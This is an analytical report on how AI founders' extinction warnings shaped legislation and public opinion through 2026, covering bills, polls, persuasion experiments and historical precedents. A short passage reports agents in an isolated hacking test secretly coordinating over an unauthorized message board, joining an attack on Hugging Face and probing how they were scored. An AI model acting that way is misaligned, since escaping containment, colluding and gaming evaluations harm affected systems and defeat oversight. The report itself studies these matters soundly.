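| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and developers must publish it |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No rule |
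| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No rule |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost for a first harmful breach | $1 million per violation |

A founder who had helped defeat one law therefore did much to shape the next. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These laws restore some of the outside checking in SB 1047, but not its shutdown rule.

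### From Hugging Face to the containment letter

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

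Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote that both companies he had worked for, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build AI that can improve itself. Several colleagues then spoke up publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

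When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction from AI, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). He was worried about losing to China and thought the United States was about a year ahead. By 14 September he was calling the issue a "hoax". The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its lead if there were a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

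Hinton briefed senators behind closed doors on 16 September, at a meeting convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other speakers: Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he thought companies' offers to slow down were better than nothing, but he wanted the government to have independent evaluators test their models. He said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that the senators responded best when he compared testing models with testing new medicines.

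That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI.

Trump, by contrast, signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves at the same event, according to Leong (2026) in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force"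 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Weeks earlier he had argued that people inside the laboratories see new risks months before anyone else, an advantage that those who follow his advice will lose.

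On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter on containment, summarised in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories ask for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record containment failures. This proposal is much more specific than either letter of 2023, and a government could adopt it without taking any view on extinction.

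### LeCun's case

The day before, in Seoul, LeCun had called an AI takeover science fiction, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds AI that learns how the physical world behaves, so he has a commercial reason to think that the current approach falls short. But he held much the same opinion for years before he founded the company. His remarks in Seoul and his earlier statements together make an argument with three parts.

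First, present systems don't understand the world. Outside mathematics and software, LeCun said, they mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated. They learn from text, and can't perceive their surroundings and predict what will happen next as a person does. A machine without this ability isn't clever enough to control humanity, and developers can adjust a language model so that it doesn't give dangerous answers.

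Second, AI will keep improving gradually in many separate areas, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. People will have time to notice problems and correct them.

Third, LeCun argues that engineers can make AI safe as they made aviation safe. He said in Seoul that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had explained in 2024 that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make a transatlantic jet safe, because nobody had invented the jet engine. Engineers made jets reliable by building and improving them. He expects future AI to predict the results of its actions and choose only actions that satisfy limits its designers have built in.

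He blamed the summer's events on bad engineering. He called them "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

The exception in the first part is large. A system needs skill in mathematics and software to break into computers or help design its successor, and it can do either without understanding how a cup falls off a table. Gradual progress is reassuring only if people use the time it gives them. Coxon feared that companies would hand AI research over to AI, which could greatly shorten that time.

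The aviation comparison supports much of what LeCun's opponents want. Jets are safe partly because governments certify each design before it carries passengers and independent investigators study every crash. The containment letter proposes something similar. Engineers also learned from crashes, each of which killed hundreds of people at most. Hinton told the *Guardian*, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." If he is right, the comparison fails for the worst case, though it would still be a good guide to smaller accidents.

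LeCun's remark that the agents at Hugging Face only did what people had asked is close to what Samuel said about machines in 1960. But Wiener had warned about machines that do what people ask when people have asked for the wrong thing.

### Founders, insiders or incidents?

By 2026, the founders had been making their case to Congress for three years. Bengio and Russell testified in July 2023 before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. That September, the two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but it did not become law. Hinton and Bengio were saying much the same things in 2026 as in 2023, so their statements alone can't explain why Congress became so much more active on AI.

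The best evidence that insiders influenced policy comes from Semafor's sources in the Senate, whom LaCasse cites. They said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also dates several new efforts to the week after employees of the two companies went public. But Thune and Klobuchar had taken a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, so the resignation probably sped up the new bill more than it inspired it.

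Hawley and Blumenthal gave a different reason when they asked on 15 September for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. Hawley was also planning a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. But they had introduced their bill in 2025, so it can't have been a response to the attack.

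Companies were also pushing for legislation. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September to ask for national safety legislation, which would suit it better than a different law in every state.

These causes are hard to separate, because Congress is usually away in August and members faced the attack, the resignation and the lobbying all at once when they returned. I suspect the incidents and the insiders did more than the founders to move Congress in 2026, though the founders had already made the subject respectable. Lieu, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, was by then promoting a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and Hinton's name helped Sanders fill a room.

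### What is law and what isn't

None of this activity had produced a federal law on the safety of advanced AI by early December 2026. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said that their negotiations were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November elections. The Sanders–Casar bill has not passed, and in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) describes AI bills still waiting in committee and quotes Sanders saying his colleagues were "beginning to wake up".

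The laws that do exist come from California, which has SB 53 and the two acts of 2026, and from the European Union, whose AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the letters, so the founders didn't start it. But Bengio helped draft the code of practice that spells out those safety duties, which is probably the most direct influence any founder has had on binding rules for AI.

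The Trump administration has also gone further than Trump's words suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the Super Intelligence Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They also say the administration's approach already amounts to approval before release. Hinton had asked for independent evaluation, but there is no sign that the White House was following his advice.

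Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

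Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. In September Hinton had given Congress a year.

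## How the public responds to experts' warnings about AI

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, pollsters found most Americans worried that AI could threaten human survival. Hinton, Bengio and other scientists had been warning of this since 2023, but people had also heard about the attack and listened to politicians argue about it. A poll can show that opinion changed after a warning, but to show that the warning caused the change, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns who receives it. To separate the influence of a founder's name from that of the argument, they also need to vary the name while keeping the words the same.

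### One question, asked since 2023

Small changes in wording can change the answers to a poll, so pollsters have to repeat the same question to compare opinion over time. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The most useful series here comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI could "cause the end of the human race".

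| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov ran both April polls in the weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov (2023) asked again in November, after Hinton had left Google and signed the extinction statement. Those are still among the best-known warnings by any founder of AI, yet concern was three points lower than in April, a difference small enough to be chance. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose six points between March and June 2025, when no founder issued a warning nearly as famous. The series starts after the pause letter, so it can't show whether that letter had already raised concern.

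The word "concerned" is also imprecise. In the second April poll, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 52% about climate change, and 25% about an alien invasion. Critics suspected that the first poll had primed people by mentioning the letter's fears in an earlier question. YouGov reordered the questions, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and again found that 46% were concerned about AI doing so.

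### The polls of autumn 2026

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. The 30-point gap between this and YouGov's 43% doesn't show a rise in concern, because Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race. Quinnipiac had also asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and opinion had hardly changed by September, when 53% expected more harm and 34% more good.

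Some of the pessimism came before the autumn. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of respondents in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can evidently accept a founder's forecast, or say they do, without basing their vote on it.

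Other pollsters asked their own questions that autumn, and their results are snapshots:

- About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
- Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found.
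- In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October.
- Worry was growing in Britain too, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described after a week of warnings.

Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Distrust of the companies gives people a reason to believe warnings about their products without trusting any scientist. It might also make warnings more credible when they come from a founder of the field who has left a company, as Hinton did, and less credible when company heads sign them, as several did in 2023. The Quinnipiac figures don't show whether either effect happened, because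 they measure trust in executives, not researchers.

### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

American opinion about AI didn't follow party lines in 2023. That August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to a YouGov survey in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). As late as June 2025, Pew found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, measured 16 separate worries about AI that October and found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern.

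In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they feared that "a technology" would end the human race. By the third week of September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough date for the split. Still, the parties had probably begun to diverge before Coxon resigned and before President Trump called the extinction risk a hoax.

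Party leaders are an obvious explanation for the partisan split over AI. Most voters can't assess an argument about AI systems, but they can see that Trump celebrates the technology with its executives and that Bernie Sanders wants to ban part of it. Hot Air's *Doomerism is Driving the Left Toward Socialism* (2026), a conservative commentary, instead attributes the split to the left's dislike of billionaires, citing a Gallup poll in which 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed building a data center in their area. The commentary is openly partisan, but resentment of rich owners could well make people readier to believe that their products are dangerous. The poll is only weak support, though, since overall, majorities of both parties opposed local data centers, and people can object to noise and electricity bills without fearing extinction.

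Republicans are divided over the AI industry. Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing quarrel between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies, and 99 senators voted in the summer of 2025 against restricting the states' power to regulate AI. Conservatives' concern about AI stayed at its 2023 level even as Trump's support for the industry grew, which suggests that party leaders' positions don't fully explain Republican voters' views.

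The founders' warnings could have had an effect despite the split. American conservatives trust scientists less than liberals do on average, so the same warning could have persuaded one group and not the other. But the split is evidence against the simplest account, in which people become afraid of a technology when they hear that its inventors are.

### Testing the arguments

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested how people respond to arguments that AI is dangerous. Around 570 Americans took part in four surveys, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

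AI Impacts tested eleven arguments about AI in a survey of 500 people, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. It did worse even than a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. This is weak evidence that citing experts is the least effective way to raise concern about AI, because only about 45 people read each argument and AI Impacts itself calls the survey small and scrappy.

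A reader of the results suggested a better explanation. The argument included the claim that experts put substantial weight on extinction, "e.g. 5%". Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so most people had started above the experts' number. Those who moved towards it would have been deferring to the experts rather than ignoring them.

In October 2025 campaigners compared messages by how well they might move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. This format makes people choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important. Respondents found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about extinction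 the least. They also found appeals to consensus less compelling than messages about concrete risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and argued for everyday themes before describing their test, so their interpretation is not neutral. The test also measures only which messages people prefer, and a message can rank last and still change someone's mind. Their data on web searches are perhaps more informative. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

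A long explanation can change people's views more than a short message, at least if they have come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk on 11 March. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

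About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, since 54 people kept their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the mean rose by only six points. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

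The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or higher before the event began. There was no comparison group, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The result is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers, but it doesn't show whether founders are more persuasive, because Soares did not found AI and everyone heard the same speaker.

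### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

Critics such as Margaret Mitchell, who accused Hinton of skipping over discrimination and fake pornography, fear that talk of extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned each participant to read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

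In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading stories about AI catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not reappear when the researchers repeated the measurement with 4,800 people. In every group, participants thought bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than extinction.

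This is the best experiment on the subject, and it suggests that warnings about AI's future risks probably don't directly distract readers from its present harms. But it can't settle the critics' larger complaint, which concerns politicians, editors and funders. They have limited time and must choose which problems to address, even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open whether warnings about the future shift funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

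Critics argue that talk of extinction hypes AI by drawing money and attention to it, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the popularity of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper grants that very abstract warnings could distract people, especially if the speaker also plays down present harms. Hinton played down such harms in his remark about Timnit Gebru's concerns.

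### The same message from a different messenger

Very few experiments have tested how people respond to the same warning about AI from different sources, and none seems to have attributed the same extinction warning to a founder of the field for some participants and to someone else for others.

YouGov came fairly close in April 2023. It divided 1,000 people at random among three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development:

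| What the question mentioned | Supported a pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the pause itself | 57% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders who had called for it, and their fears | 61% |
| The technology leaders, their fears and the critics' reply | 60% |

With about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The second version added both the signatories' standing and their reasons, so even a larger difference would not have isolated the effect of who they were. The term "technology leaders" is also vague, since a respondent might have pictured either Bengio or Elon Musk, who both signed the letter.

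*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell and one from Bill Joy's 2000 essay. These two passages differ in argument as well as author, so any difference in how the experts responded to them could come from either.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a short favourable or unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, with the same message attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The favourable text raised it by 20 or 21 points, depending on the source. The source clearly affected only one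 of the many outcomes they measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI.

The content of the text therefore mattered a great deal, while its source had almost no effect. But the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on science. Hinton's warning is also unusual because he is a famous founder speaking against his own life's work, which the scientist was not. And people may be more willing to trust any source about electricity use than about extinction.

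A 1951 experiment on persuasion used the name of a founding researcher. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had Yale students read articles on four subjects and randomly varied the source named for each. An article on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed either to J. Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the four subjects, the credible sources at first changed opinion about three times as much as the others. Four weeks later the advantage had gone, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. The contrast between sources was extreme, and distrust of *Pravda* may explain more of the initial difference than respect for Oppenheimer does. If the pattern holds for AI, a founder's name would make people more likely to accept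 a warning at first but would matter less over time.

### What happens when people learn that scientists agree

Researchers know much more about how people respond to being told what most climate scientists think than about how they respond to experts' warnings about AI. Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. According to the "gateway belief" theory, correcting this estimate makes people more convinced that humans are warming the planet, which makes them more worried and therefore more willing to support action. Experiments in the United States found small increases in all three.

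In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They told others this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. It changed people's own beliefs and worry much less, by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists call the problem a crisis made no further difference. The message worked somewhat better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, so it did not widen the political divide.

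Telling the public that experts agree can correct a misunderstanding when the experts do agree. One reason to doubt that this would work for AI is that the field's founders disagree about the risk. An accurate report of researchers' views might even reassure people. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, less than half the median that AI Impacts found among ordinary Americans.

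A little disagreement among experts can reduce public support for acting on their warnings. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced Americans' support for regulation. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people exact counts of how many experts were on each side of a question. When he added one comment from each side, they became worse at telling near-unanimity from a real split. A news story that quotes Hinton and then LeCun also presents one comment from each side. In YouGov's test, by contrast, mentioning the critics of a pause barely affected support for it, but the test did not name the critics or say that any of them had founded the field.

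Third, the climate message hardly changed what people wanted governments to do. This may matter less for AI, because most Americans already support safety standards. A founding researcher who wants a law needs to make people care enough to press Congress more than to change their minds, and none of these experiments measured that.

### What a founder's name is known to do

The main evidence that experts have moved public opinion about AI is observational. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman applied the theory of social amplification of risk to Twitter data. The theory holds that people learn of most dangers from others, and that experts, journalists and organisations make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass the news on. The public reaction can then have further effects, such as new institutes or government inquiries. In most applications of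 the theory, an event such as an accident starts the process, but Neri and Cozman found that experts' statements started it in the case of AI.

Their timing makes sense, but tweets can't show what would have happened if the experts had kept quiet, and Twitter users don't represent the whole public. One of the most widely reported warnings of late 2014 came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who, like Nick Bostrom, was not a founder of AI.

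Nobody has yet shown that a founder's name, apart from the argument and the news around it, makes the public more worried about AI. The most closely related experiments suggest that the name has little effect on people who are already reading the warning, though none of them tested a name like Hinton's. The name's main effect may be to get the warning reported, which these experiments would miss because they give every participant the text to read. Most people would never have come across Hinton's fears about AI if newspapers had not considered his resignation newsworthy.

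## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Officials or the press listened to the founders in almost every historical case, so being heard can't explain why some founders changed policy and others didn't. The table lists one main statement from each case, and the last column gives the years until the first official step in the direction the founder wanted. Robert Kehoe wanted nothing to change, so his row gives the years until the government overruled him.

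| Case | Statement | Kind | Heard | Acted on | Borne out | Years until policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Kehoe, from 1925: no danger to the public | Dismissal | Yes | Yes | No | 48 |
| Nuclear weapons | Oppenheimer's committee, 1949: don't rush to build a hydrogen bomb | Alarm | Yes | No | Partly | Never |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's group, 1974: some experiments may be dangerous | Alarm | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | 2 |
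| Ozone | Molina and Rowland, 1974: CFCs destroy ozone | Alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 in the US, 13 for a treaty |
| Climate | James Hansen, 1988: warming has begun | Alarm | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4, for a treaty without binding cuts |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, 1986: self-copying machines could destroy life | Alarm | Yes | Barely | Untested | 17, for a law ordering a study |
| Embryo editing | Baltimore, Berg, Doudna and others, 2015: no edited babies yet | Alarm | Yes | Partly | Somebody made them; harm unknown | Under 1 in the US |
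| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists, 2024: nobody should make them | Alarm | Yes | By funders more than governments | Unknown | Under 2, for British guidance |
| AI | Hinton, Bengio and others, 2023: risk of extinction | Alarm | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Under 1, for a British testing institute |

The comparison depends a good deal on which statement is chosen for each case. If the nuclear row used the British calculation of 1940, it would show a government acting within two years on advice that was broadly right. The table contains few dismissals, partly because there is no date to record when a law is never passed.

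After six of the eight warnings, governments took a first step within four years, but most of those steps were small. Within that time, only the warnings about recombinant DNA and CFCs had led to rules that restricted what people were already doing.

### Five explanations

Disagreement among founders seems to let politicians pick the founder they prefer more than it stops them from acting. Founders might succeed when they agree with one another. The hydrogen bomb best supports this idea, because Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence contradicted Oppenheimer's committee, and Truman could follow eminent physicists whichever way he decided. AI supports it least, because Britain set up its institute within six months of the extinction statement even though the field's founders quarrel in public.

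Scientists' control over the work may also help explain why some warnings led to policy, but it wasn't necessary. In 1974 only a few laboratories could splice genes, they all observed the moratorium, and the government had little to do beyond adopting rules that scientists had drafted. Rowland and Molina had no control over aerosol production, and they still got a ban.

A warning should also have more effect if it asks for something specific and easy to do. The CFC case is unusually good evidence for this because the same two chemists made the same claim about every use of the gases. The US government banned CFCs in most spray cans, where substitutes were ready, but not in refrigerators, where they weren't. The mirror-bacteria warning is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. Its signatories named the research they wanted to stop, and hardly anyone wants to do it, but no country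 seems to have passed a law against it, perhaps because it is too easy to postpone banning something nobody is doing.

A visible event can force a decision. China wrote its criminal law on embryo editing after He Jiankui's experiment, though the experiment may have replaced the founders' warning more than it reinforced it. By contrast, five men died at the Bayway refinery seven months before the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline, but sales resumed the year after the conference. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites research by Thomas Birkland that helps to explain the difference. According to that research, a disaster is more likely to change what governments work on if its cause and harm are clear and organised groups are ready to use it. The Bayway deaths made clear that workers in the plant were in danger, but not that people in the street were.

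The last explanation is that founders win when no strong interest opposes them. Leaded gasoline fits this, since it stayed in use for a long time with the support of GM, DuPont and Standard Oil. The main exception is the American ban on CFC sprays, which was adopted even though DuPont had disputed the theory behind it. However, DuPont could still sell CFCs for most other uses.

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of those combinations, so comparing the cases cannot separate these explanations. The explanations also overlap, since a request that is cheap to carry out meets less opposition. Cost has the best support, because spray cans and refrigerators differed in little else that mattered.

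### Windows and advisers

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a way to combine such conditions. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that, in his account, policy changes when officials are paying attention to a problem, a feasible and affordable solution already exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them. When Rowland and Molina's warning drew attention to spray cans, shops could already sell other kinds. After James Hansen's testimony, Congress was paying attention, but it had no cheap replacement for coal and the White House had little interest in finding one. In autumn 2026 members of Congress had AI bills ready, but the president opposed regulation.

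Signé describes a later refinement in which an issue needs one window to get onto the agenda and another to get a decision. Climate in 1988 and AI in 2026 both seem to have got through only the first. But a framework this flexible can explain almost any outcome afterwards. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the complaint that researchers often fail to define or measure the framework's terms consistently.

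In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers. An advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, while a broker clarifies or widens the options and leaves the choice to others. Rowland was an advocate when he told Congress that companies should stop using CFC propellants. Berg's group began by advocating a pause and moved closer to brokering when it proposed graded precautions at Asilomar. Rowland and Berg's group both changed policy, so neither role seems to be necessary for success. Pielke thinks committees make better brokers than individuals do, because each expert has biases and gaps in knowledge. Bengio is an advocate in his own essays and a broker as chairman of a report that makes no recommendations.

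### Late lessons and false alarms

Larger collections of warnings exist, but they have their own biases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers how governments responded to hazards, in two volumes. All 14 case studies in the first volume (2001) were "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody acted on them in time. The agency attributes such delays to the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, institutions that favoured the status quo, and opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments of the day. According to PreventionWeb, scientists in some of the second volume's cases (2013) downplayed risks, sometimes under pressure from vested interests.

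The agency deliberately commissioned authors who had already worked extensively on their subjects. Herbert Needleman, a longtime opponent of the lead industry, co-wrote the chapter on lead. Such a collection can show how governments come to ignore good warnings, but not what share of warnings are good. For the first volume, the editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but found none of the replies suitable.

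The second volume tried to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms (this Hansen is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist). They took most of the cases from four publications and checked each against international scientific reviews where these existed, then national ones, then journal articles. They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions:

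1. Authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Their list of all 88 cases divides as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Loss of ozone |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
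| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The four examples were saccharin, the American government's slowness to allow irradiated food, its plan to plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did little damage that year, and its mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

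The swine flu programme is a useful check on the five explanations because its experts had almost everything that helps a founder to persuade a government, and they were wrong. After an outbreak at an army base, the experts whom President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Their request was specific and cost $135 million, and only a few people in Congress objected. Ford signed the funding into law about four months after the outbreak. The epidemic never came. Some 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then, officials had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

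In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review, Cox (2007) argued that its criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, the reviewers had, for example, treated statistical associations as causes and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. If Cox is right, the method could hardly have found many false alarms, even if they were common.

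The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, objected in an article for Cambridge Network that the definition excludes every scare that never led to a rule. It also considered the whole volume political, and quoted a preface about "corrosive pathologies of inequality". The article wrongly lists the MMR vaccine among the unsettled cases, but its point about the definition matters here because anyone judging founders needs to know how often warnings are wrong, including those governments ignored, and Hansen and Tickner were studying only how often governments regulate needlessly.

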